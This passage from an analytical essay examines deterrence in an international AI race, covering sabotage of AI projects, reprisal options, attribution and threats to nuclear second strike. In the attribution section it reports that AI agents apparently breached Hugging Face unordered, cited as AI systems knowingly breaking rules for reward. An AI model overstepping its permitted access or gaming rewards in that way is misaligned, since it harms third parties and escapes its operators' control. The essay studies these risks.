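The copies are also useless without computers. Suppose that A has ten copies of its weights and three reserve data centres, and that B has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each copy and each data centre, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, but for the data centres it is only 49 per cent. A therefore has about a 44 per cent chance of still being able to run its model in a reserve data centre. Having a hundred copies would raise this only to 49 per cent, while adding seven data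 centres would raise it to about 80 per cent.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A few servers can run one copy of a large model, though running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. After an attack, an AI power might therefore be unable to build a better AI but still able to use the one it had. That AI might be good enough to help its hackers and military planners, but it would not be superintelligent if the attack had come in time.

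Bombing data centres would leave most of A's researchers alive, and they would still know how to train advanced models. B could try to kill them, but that would make it much harder to present the attack as a limited act of self-defence. The researchers couldn't use most of their knowledge until they had new computers, but better algorithms might reduce the number they needed.

A could also fall back on *open models*, whose weights anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April. GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, though the two scores' margins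 of error overlap.

If these figures are about right, destroying every copy of A's best model would not set A's AI back very far. But they may be too optimistic. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and if that applied to Epoch's estimate too, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Epoch's comparison also leaves out any stronger models that laboratories have not released. A four-month gap matters more when AI is improving faster, and in an intelligence recursion, a model from four months earlier might be badly outdated.

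An open model also gives A no advantage over B, which can download the same one. If A is the United States, it might have to rely on a Chinese model in a conflict with China, since the highest-scoring open models in Epoch's list are Chinese. A government would want to check such a model for hidden faults before using it on a military network, and the check would take time. An open model is more useful for keeping A's defences and research going than for recovering its lead.

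### The means of reprisal

Unlike a disarming nuclear strike, an attack on an AI project destroys computers and leaves A's aircraft, submarines and nuclear missiles intact. If A is a major military power, B can be almost certain that A will be able to hit back, but would be unsure whether A would choose to and what it would use.

| Means | Likely damage | Speed | Dependence on surviving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
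| Cyberattack | From brief disruption to long failures of power or banking; hard to predict | Hours if A has already broken in, otherwise weeks or months | Moderate to high |
| Strikes on data centres | Billions of dollars and months or years of lost computing; fairly few deaths | Hours to days if the targets are in range | Low |
| Economic measures | Potentially very large, but shared with A and its allies | A day to announce, months to take full effect | None |
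| Other conventional attacks | From one lost base to a major war | Hours to weeks | Low, unless the forces rely on the lost data centres |
| Nuclear attack | Catastrophic | Under an hour for missiles | None, if command systems still work |

These are rough judgements, and the damage would depend on the target. Losing its AI would weaken A's cyberattacks more than its other means of retaliation, because advanced AI could help A find weaknesses in B's networks and exploit many of them at once. Human hackers can still do a lot without it, especially if they broke into those networks before B attacked. But A can often use a weakness only once, because B repairs it after discovering how A got in. A may also have little idea beforehand how much damage a cyberattack will do, which makes it a poor way to send a measured warning.

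Striking B's data centres would be the most obviously proportionate reply, and Iran and Ukraine have shown that a few drones can do lasting damage. But both had targets nearby, with the Gulf sites within 200 miles of Iran. The United States and China would have to hit targets deep inside each other's territory, probably with long-range missiles or bombers, and the country under attack might fear that these carried nuclear weapons. A state with few AI data centres, such as Russia, would also lose little from such a reply, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that this sort of state might prefer a preventive war to falling hopelessly behind. To deter it, A would have to threaten something else it valued.

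A could retaliate economically without any AI. It could stop selling B chips, machinery or minerals, seize B's assets abroad, or persuade allies to do the same. The United States has the most influence over advanced chips, and China over rare earth minerals. These measures seldom work quickly, and A may already have used some of them in the competition that led to the attack. They would also be expensive for A while it was trying to rebuild. TIME's essay calls American dependence on Taiwan for AI chips a glaring vulnerability, and this dependence would hurt the United States most just after it had lost many of its chips.

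A could use conventional forces against a target other than a data centre, such as the base from which B launched its attack. This would not require much AI today, but A's armed forces may come to depend on commercial data centres for intelligence or planning. An attack on A's AI project could then weaken its forces as well, so A would be wise to keep separate computers for its military, just as B needed a second way of sending a launch order in the earlier nuclear example.

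Nuclear weapons could do the most damage and depend least on AI, but A would struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over ruined buildings. The threat might be more believable if the attack had killed thousands of people or caused the power grid to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival seems eager to test that threshold. An AI data centre may or may not count as critical infrastructure, and a corrupted training run almost certainly would not. Although A could launch its missiles within minutes, it might need weeks to discover that anyone had tampered with its model.

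## Whether doubt about an AI rival's reprisal would deter

Suppose State B is falling behind in AI and is considering attacking State A's leading project. B does not know what A would have left afterwards or how A would respond. If existential deterrence carries over from nuclear weapons to AI, this doubt should be enough to stop the attack.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. B may have located A's largest data centres without knowing how many copies of its best model A has stored elsewhere, how much computing power A's armed forces keep in reserve, or whether a laboratory has a stronger model that it has never released. B may also not know whether A has already broken into its networks, and Rendall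 and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware of such a breach.

B also can't be sure how severely A would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. IAPS adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so A might see an attack on it as more aggressive than B intended.

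A would not have to announce what it would do. IAPS observes that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would shoot. IAPS makes this point about threats to sabotage AI projects, but it applies equally to threats of reprisal. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that would exploit such doubts. The United States could commit to massive retaliation, protect its AI projects, and make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced they were, where to strike and what would follow. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

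This resembles Avery Goldstein's argument that a small nuclear arsenal deters because the attacker has to be sure that nothing would survive. But A's armed forces would survive an attack on its AI project, so B would mainly be unsure whether A had the will to use them, which is closer to the doubt that Bundy relied on. Hidden copies of a model would help A recover, but they would add little to B's fears if A already had nuclear weapons. They would matter more if A had a strong AI industry and weak armed forces, though B would then have less to fear from A.

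### A delay is not a lost city

A small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter because the damage would be so great. Sabotaging an AI project would usually do far less damage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers could recover from a corrupted training run by restoring an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued, more slowly. The essay reports no game in which even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or missile strikes halted AI development, though it concedes the sample is small.

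The inequality used earlier for nuclear attacks shows how much this matters. A threat deters if the chance that the victim carries it out exceeds (V + W − I) / (V + D), where V is the prize, W is what the attacker loses by waiting, I is the harm the attacker suffers even without retaliation, and D is the damage from retaliation. For a developer deciding whether to race, the threat is sabotage, and D is whatever the developer loses to sabotage beyond the prize. The numbers below are illustrative, with I set to zero.

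| Decision | V | W | D | Threshold chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A races, and B may sabotage the project | 100 | 0 | 5 | about 95% |
| B sabotages the project, and A may make a limited reprisal | 1 | 20 | 5 | above 100% |
| B sabotages the project, and A may make a nuclear reprisal | 1 | 20 | 100 | about 21% |

A will race unless it thinks sabotage is almost certain to succeed. B will sabotage A's project even if it is sure of a limited reprisal, because it would lose 5 from the reprisal but 20 from waiting. Only a much worse reprisal, such as a nuclear one, would deter B, and the chance of it would have to be about one in five. B might well doubt that A would run such a risk of nuclear war over a corrupted training run.

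A could combine the two kinds of reprisal by threatening a limited one that is certain to come and might grow into a nuclear war. With the same figures, B should hold back if it thinks the chance of escalation is more than about 16 per cent. This applies Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" to AI. A would not have to decide to use nuclear weapons, but it would have to accept a serious danger of losing control.

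The second row of the table assumes that sabotage would remove all of the danger B fears. Critics of MAIM, the proposal to deter AI racing by threatening sabotage, doubt this. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal soon after it appeared, in the RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections, as Mazarr summarises it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

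If sabotage achieves less, B has less reason to risk a reprisal. Suppose it would avert only a quarter of the loss that B expects from waiting. B will suffer the other three-quarters whatever it does, so the loss that counts in the inequality falls from 20 to 5. A limited reprisal that was certain to follow would then leave B indifferent, and a nuclear reprisal would deter B if its chance were about 6 per cent. Weaker sabotage therefore makes A's threat of reprisal more effective. It also gives A less to fear from racing, which is bad for MAIM.

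Leaders may also dislike risk more than these averages imply. MIRI accepts that a government could give up a project if it thought it would probably lose a huge investment or start a war, even when the possible gains were large enough to justify the gamble. But MIRI thinks sabotage would not frighten a state that saw superintelligence as a matter of survival unless it led to attacks on other targets.

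### What the loser of the race could still do

Tan is more pessimistic. He writes that there is "no credible threat of a second strike" in the AI race, because whoever first deploys an AI they can control will dominate everyone else. He therefore thinks fear of catastrophe won't restrain the competitors, even if they know that an uncontrolled AI could ruin them all.

His model has two competitors, and each can deploy its AI or wait. Suppose that controlled AI is worth 40 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that the winner keeps control, and if it does not, both sides lose 200. A can then expect:

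- 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18 if it deploys first
- −0.2 × 200 = −40 if B deploys first

A and B would both be better off if neither deployed, but A would rather deploy than let B do so. A worse catastrophe does not change that preference, because it lowers A's payoff by the same amount whichever of them deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the situations in which competitors race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, and shows that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

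The result depends on how little the loser keeps. If p is the chance of keeping control, P the prize, h the loser's share of it and C the cost of deploying, leading is better than following when

p(1 − 2h)P > C.

With the figures above, A would still rather lead if the loser kept a tenth of the prize, but not if the loser kept more than about 34 per cent. If the two sides shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to go first. Tan therefore recommends an agreement to share the gains.

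The result depends even more on the assumption that the loser cannot hurt the winner. Suppose that B, after losing the race, had a 20 per cent chance of retaliating and lowering A's payoff by 120. A's expected payoff from deploying first would fall by 24, to −42, which is worse than letting B win. The threat would deter A because retaliation would harm A alone, whereas an uncontrolled AI would harm both. Tan uses the same principle when he suggests that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. His model assumes that the loser has no second strike, so it can't show that this would be true of a real loser.

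Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate completely. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They think dominance may depend on the size of the lead, not on reaching a particular level first. An AI fifteen generations ahead of its rivals might let its owner dominate them, but one a single generation ahead might not. The loser could keep the gap small by stealing the leading model. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly to give reason to expect a sudden surge in production. If AI improved so fast that its owner lost control of it, no state would have won.

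A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article agrees that the gap between rivals is what counts, but argues that a lead of a few months could grow very large if AI systems were doing the research. This is a good reason not to assume that the gap will stay small, but it doesn't show that the loser would be helpless.

For deterrence, however, B's beliefs matter more. If B's leaders are convinced that losing the race means losing their country, they may attack even if the fear is groundless. IAPS estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, IAPS sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as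 predicted. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they imply a substantial chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down.

### When doubt hastens an attack

A's secrecy makes B less sure what A could do in reprisal, but it also makes B less sure how close A is to superintelligence. Suppose that B sees a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear reprisal and would be deterred only by a chance of at least 21 per cent. A then moves much of its computing power to secret sites and stops publishing its research, and B raises its estimate to 25 per cent. That would deter B if the threshold had stayed the same, but B now fears that A is about to win, and the loss it expects from waiting has doubled from 20 to 40. This raises the threshold to about 41 per cent, so B has a stronger reason to attack than before.

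Hidden nuclear weapons create less of this problem. They may frighten B, but they will not become far more powerful while B hesitates, the way a hidden AI project might.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why B would find it hard to follow A's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but new algorithms, better model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts that leave spies no time to react, and it is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States that were working on advanced models when the article appeared. Better spying is also risky, because an agent who can measure a rival's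 progress may be able to steal its work.

A government could misjudge a rival's AI program in either direction. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what looks like a race to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Alternatively, American spies might miss a new type of model until it was too late. A government that fears the second mistake more than the first will tend to attack early. Its rival can foresee this and may attack even earlier, as in the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

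How quickly B must decide can matter more than how little it knows. If superintelligence is probably years away, B can wait for better information and still attack later. If B thinks A might finish next month, waiting could mean losing its last chance to attack. Suppose that B would lose 100 if A won and that sabotage would prevent this. With a 2 per cent chance that A finishes before B can look again, and with V = 1 and D = 5, the threshold is 50 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent, even the certainty of a limited reprisal will not stop B.

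More information is not always calming either. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reassure both sides while superintelligence is far off. But if B learned that A was almost ready, B might rush out its own unsafe AI in self-defence, or attack A's project instead.

Another difficulty, according to MIRI, is that nobody has found a good red line for sabotage. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The deterring state needs a line that its rival can't avoid crossing, that it can monitor and that it can explain. It must be able and willing to act, the harm it threatens must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits. A ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves meets the first three conditions poorly, because a developer can hand them a little more of the work each month. States could threaten sabotage to make their rivals accept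 inspections, but without inspections they might not know when to carry out the threat.

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article replies that a rival could notice and disrupt fully automated research by thousands of AI systems. IAPS adds that gradual escalation can show where the lines are even if nobody has announced them. Both replies are plausible if progress is fairly slow. If it is fast, the rival may have to act on the first clear sign that A has crossed the line or lose the chance to stop it.

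The demand behind A's threat of reprisal, "do not bomb our data centres", is much clearer than MAIM's "do not get too close to superintelligence", and A would know at once if B ignored it. Most of the objections to MAIM's red lines therefore don't apply to a threat to answer an open attack, though they still apply to a threat to answer secret sabotage, which A may mistake for an ordinary engineering failure.

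Doubt about what superintelligence could do may itself restrain B. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A government might take that risk again if it could see AI systems rapidly improving themselves, or if a race over AI had worsened an existing crisis over Taiwan.

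*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to fight over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI takes the paper to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world might make them more likely to attack. In the inequality, the cost of waiting is close to zero for a leader who does not believe in superintelligence, so even a small chance of a serious reprisal will deter him. If he comes to believe in it, the same chance may no longer be enough.

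This is why MIRI says that uncertainty "cuts both ways". It can make leaders cautious, or it can make them assume the worst and act first. The outcome depends on whether B fears what A would do after an attack more than what A will do without one. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly with RAND, covers a related disagreement about whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. The two dangers are hard to separate, because ambiguity is most alarming to a government that already thinks it is in a race.

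### Finding out who did it

A threat of reprisal also depends on A being able to identify its attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out a breach that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, had disclosed days earlier. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to gain a reward.

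OpenAI could inspect its own systems, yet it did not make the connection until days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A foreign government would have had much less to go on. If Hugging Face had been a military laboratory and A had promised to retaliate at once, A might have struck a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Waiting for proof would have given the real attacker time to do more damage or hide the evidence.

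Nobody is known to have ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and this creates another problem for deterrence. A threat works by influencing someone's decision, so it could make B supervise its agents more carefully, but it can't deter B from an attack that B never chose to make. A government that did order an attack could also say that its agents had acted alone. Wildeford and Delaney had already warned that advanced AI might imitate another country's coding style, and that a victim might not know whom to punish if the attackers were a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator.

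The chance of a reprisal is at most the chance that A identifies the attacker. Suppose A would retaliate with nuclear weapons 40 per cent of the time if it were certain who had attacked, well above the threshold of 21 per cent. If A can identify the attacker only half the time, the chance of a nuclear reprisal drops to 20 per cent, just below the threshold.

A delay also weakens some of the best arguments for fearing retaliation. Boyd thought that leaders might strike back in the confusion after a nuclear attack, or that officers might do so without orders. A government that spends weeks examining computer logs is likely to be calmer, and its allies will have time to urge restraint. The government may decide a reprisal is no longer worth the risk, especially if its engineers have already restored the project.

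But a late reprisal can still deter an attacker that expects to be found out. A delay of days is short compared with the months or years that A might need to replace a large data centre. The case may also make attribution look easier than it would be between states, because OpenAI investigated and published its findings, while a hostile government would keep quiet. A missile attack would be far easier to trace. Doubt about A's reprisal should therefore deter open attacks better than secret ones, and B could begin with secret attacks.

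### Making an attack less tempting

If B attacks because it is afraid to wait, A can reduce the danger by making waiting safer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They admit that this would be very hard if a rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But a real government would have doubts, perhaps about whether AI could confer such power, whether the United States was on course to get it, and whether the United States would then attack.

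These doubts reduce B's expected loss from waiting. Suppose B values its independence at 160. If B is certain on all three points, its expected loss is 160, and even a certain nuclear reprisal with D = 100 will not deter it. If it gives each point an even chance, the expected loss is an eighth of that, or 20, and the threshold is again 21 per cent. American promises could lower the threshold further even if B only partly trusted them. If they halved B's estimate of the chance of an American attack, it would fall to about 11 per cent.

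Patell and Guest identify two reasons why B might not trust American promises at all. A government that would suffer politically for breaking its word today may not care about that once it has overwhelming power. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power tempts the current ones. One remedy they discuss is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow. This could help if B could check the rules and believed that the United States could not rewrite them at will.

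Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states should not race to AGI in the first place. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. After allowing for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the results differently:

| What the two states do | Result for A |
|---|---|
| Neither races | 5 |
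| A races alone | 3 |
| Both race | 1 |
| B races alone | 0 |

A now does best by holding back if B does too, but it should still race if it is sure that B will race. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is more than one in three. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter in the paper, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, A can have good reason to hold back without being confident that B will.

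Deterrence could reduce what a state expects to gain from racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time for safety research and negotiation. They do not think it would last, because better algorithms and training spread across many scattered computers would eventually make large data centres less important. They also worry that a state under constant threat would train its AI systems to defeat its rivals, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power. They are undecided about deterrence but firmly favour cooperation, with inspections and penalties for cheating. Repeated threats could also undermine cooperation by making governments too hostile to negotiate.

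Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however the AI race turns out, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive another's lead has less reason to attack while it still can. But some kinds of protection could prompt an attack. If A buries its data centres, B may conclude that it must attack before A finishes. B can wait longer if it secures its power grid and military command systems against an AI-assisted attack, so A has an interest in letting B strengthen these defences.

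## Whether an AI lead could remove the doubt that protects nuclear arsenals

State B may not need good AI to survive A's lead. If B could still destroy some of A's cities after a disarming strike, A has a strong reason not to threaten B's existence, however far ahead A's AI is. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the United States has little power to make either country give way on matters it considers vital.

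B's fear of losing the AI race should therefore depend on whether superintelligence would let A destroy B's nuclear arsenal too. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes two possibilities. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. B could lose fairly little by waiting in the first case and an enormous amount in the second.

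A could try to prevent retaliation by finding and destroying B's weapons, cutting them off from B's leaders, or shooting down the missiles that survive. Governments have worked on all three for decades, and AI might improve each.

### Finding the weapons

Missile silos stay in one place, but submarines and missiles carried on trucks are hard to find. The United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI could search this data quickly and combine clues too faint for a person to notice. If it narrowed the area where a weapon might be, an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover that area. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines a dense network of satellites watching land and sea, with underwater drones to follow any submarine they detect. Such a network would continue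 the improvement in sensors that Lieber and Press described.

On land, A would have to locate every truck-mounted launcher, pass the positions to its own forces and strike before the trucks moved. The sea is a greater obstacle. Radar hardly penetrates water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Covering even part of an ocean would take a huge number of drones, most of which can't stay out for long or communicate well without revealing their positions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that better AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics.

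A would also have to succeed against every target at once. Suppose that B has three submarines at sea, and that AI raises A's chance of destroying each one from 80 to 99 per cent. If the attempts are independent, A's chance of destroying all three rises from 51 to 97 per cent. But Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so A would still face a 3 per cent chance of national ruin.

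B can hide its weapons better without matching A's technology. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move the real ones under cloud cover, and play recordings of submarines underwater. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who has written a book on AI and deterrence under uncertainty, argues that AI may help the side hiding weapons as much as the side looking for them. AI could act as a "fog-of-war machine". In the Modern War Institute article's account, such a machine might slip fake images into a satellite feed or steer underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with the fear of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could enable a disarming strike.

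Even a great power can hide its weapons badly for years. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose work Winter-Levy cites, think the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Still, the United States never came close to being able to disarm it.

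### Disabling command and communications

As in the earlier examples, cutting B's leader off from his launchers could stop B from firing any of its missiles, however many survived. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, and the hardest to judge from outside. Pimpale doubts that A could take over B's warning systems outright, but he thinks AI tools for finding software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, could help A delay those systems or make B trust them less.

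Hackers can't reach every part of a nuclear command network. Some of the equipment may not be digital, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, and the Modern War Institute article gives an estimate of more than 250. A would probably have to break into B's networks well before attacking and stay there unnoticed. If B found the intruder, it might conclude that a disarming strike was about to begin.

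B can also arrange to retaliate without a working command system. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that an attack on the command system would delay B's decisions by minutes or hours at most. A could still use that time to hunt for B's remaining weapons.

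### Stopping the surviving missiles

A missile defence has to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, and hit objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, all in less than half an hour. AI could help predict the objects' paths and pick out the real warheads. But it would have to learn from data about B's decoys, and B could keep its decoys secret or stage misleading tests.

Cost has been at least as great an obstacle. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so B can add missiles more cheaply than A can stop them. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while B's costs stayed the same, A would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork.

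Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold saving, which his figures do not support. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. He also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where he hopes for much cheaper components.

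*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to be reasonably sure of destroying a single modern North Korean missile, because it would have to spread them around the whole planet. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. The same interceptors could guard against missiles launched elsewhere, but B could overwhelm them by firing many missiles from one place. B could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, and a poorer state could try to smuggle in a bomb, as Boyd imagined.

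A defence is much more useful after a successful first strike. Suppose that B has 300 missiles, that A's strike has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, and that A's defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each survivor. If all these chances are independent, the strike alone has about a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping every missile, and the defence alone has practically none. Together they have a 55 per cent chance, which still leaves a 45 per cent chance that A is hit. To reduce that to 1 per cent, A would have to cut each missile's chance of getting through from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30,000.

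An imperfect strike might still benefit the attacker. Winter-Levy notes that American governments, unlike most academic specialists, have long thought that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the governments are right, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible, because it would reduce both the chance of retaliation and the expected damage from it.

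### Why the forecasts differ

Pimpale thinks a superpower with a large AI lead might become able to disarm its rivals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive, though they allow that very rapid AI progress could change their minds. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear arsenals only give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop its own AI. All three expect the lagging state to respond to the danger, but they disagree about whether it could respond fast enough.

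Much depends on how far ahead A is and for how long. Winter-Levy compares how fast A turns better AI into military power with how fast B adapts. He thinks B would usually keep up because many countermeasures are cheap. But if AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, B might be vulnerable for a while. Pimpale assumes that A's lead lasts long enough for A to complete several enormous projects, and that B's costs do not fall in the meantime.

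The answer may also depend on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that the United States could disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use it to build new weapons. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay expects its economy and armed forces to become obsolete. Russia could then collapse without a war, as the Soviet Union did. Small nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. North Korea is an awkward case for the prediction of collapse, since it has been far poorer than its enemies for decades yet has kept its regime and its bombs.

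Another difference is how long things take to build. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years, and a rival could use that time to add warheads or sabotage the project. But a state trying to protect its arsenal can be slower still. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but admit that this might start an arms race. B could deploy decoys and netting much sooner than a new submarine if it knew what it had to hide from.

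A state might not know that its nuclear arsenal had become vulnerable to a rival with better AI. Suppose A has the lead in AI, and B needs two years to respond to a new threat after noticing it. If A has to spend three years launching satellites that B can see, B will be ready a year early. But if A finds a better way to analyse pictures it already has, it might need only three months, and B might notice nothing. B could then be vulnerable for years. Winter-Levy raises this possibility as a reason to expect better intelligence analysis to open larger windows of vulnerability than new hardware would. But A could gain only so much in secret, because better analysis can't shoot down a missile or locate a submarine that left no trace in the data.

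### Trusting an untested plan

Even if a disarming strike were possible, A's leader would have to believe it would work before ordering it. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system knew for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk the country on it. A could not rehearse the strike. It could not even test its malware on B's command network, because B might mistake the test for a real attack. A would have to use a simulation, which would be only as good as A's knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world.

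Suppose that A's AI gives its plan a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The president thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI has misunderstood something important, such as which launchers are decoys, in which case the plan would have only an even chance of success. He should then put the chance of retaliation at about 5 per cent, fifty times the AI's figure. His estimate would hardly change if the AI improved its plan to 99.99 per cent, but it would fall if he had better reason to trust the AI.

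This is a new form of Avery Goldstein's first-strike uncertainty, and it could protect B even if A's plan would work. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation would deter a president who had little to fear from waiting, but not one who, as in the earlier examples, would be deterred only by a chance of at least 21 per cent.

A president might also trust the AI too much. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. In one experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other reliable indicators contradicted it. Experience usually corrects such mistakes, but no government will have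 experience of disarming strikes before it has to decide on one.

Leaders may instead take confidence from conventional wars. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that both supporters and critics of President Trump called the American and Israeli bombing of Iran in 2026 "exquisite". The attack killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its commanders, and the article warns that the AI-assisted intelligence behind it could encourage pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces. But Iran was still able to send drones against data centres in the Gulf a day after the war began, and if those had been nuclear weapons, the attack would have been judged a failure.

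Moral restraint may matter as well as confidence that a first strike would succeed. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Pimpale suggests that a disarming strike using very accurate weapons with small warheads could kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. That would make the strike easier to order. It would also leave most of B's people alive but exposed to further attack by A, so B would have more to lose by retaliating.

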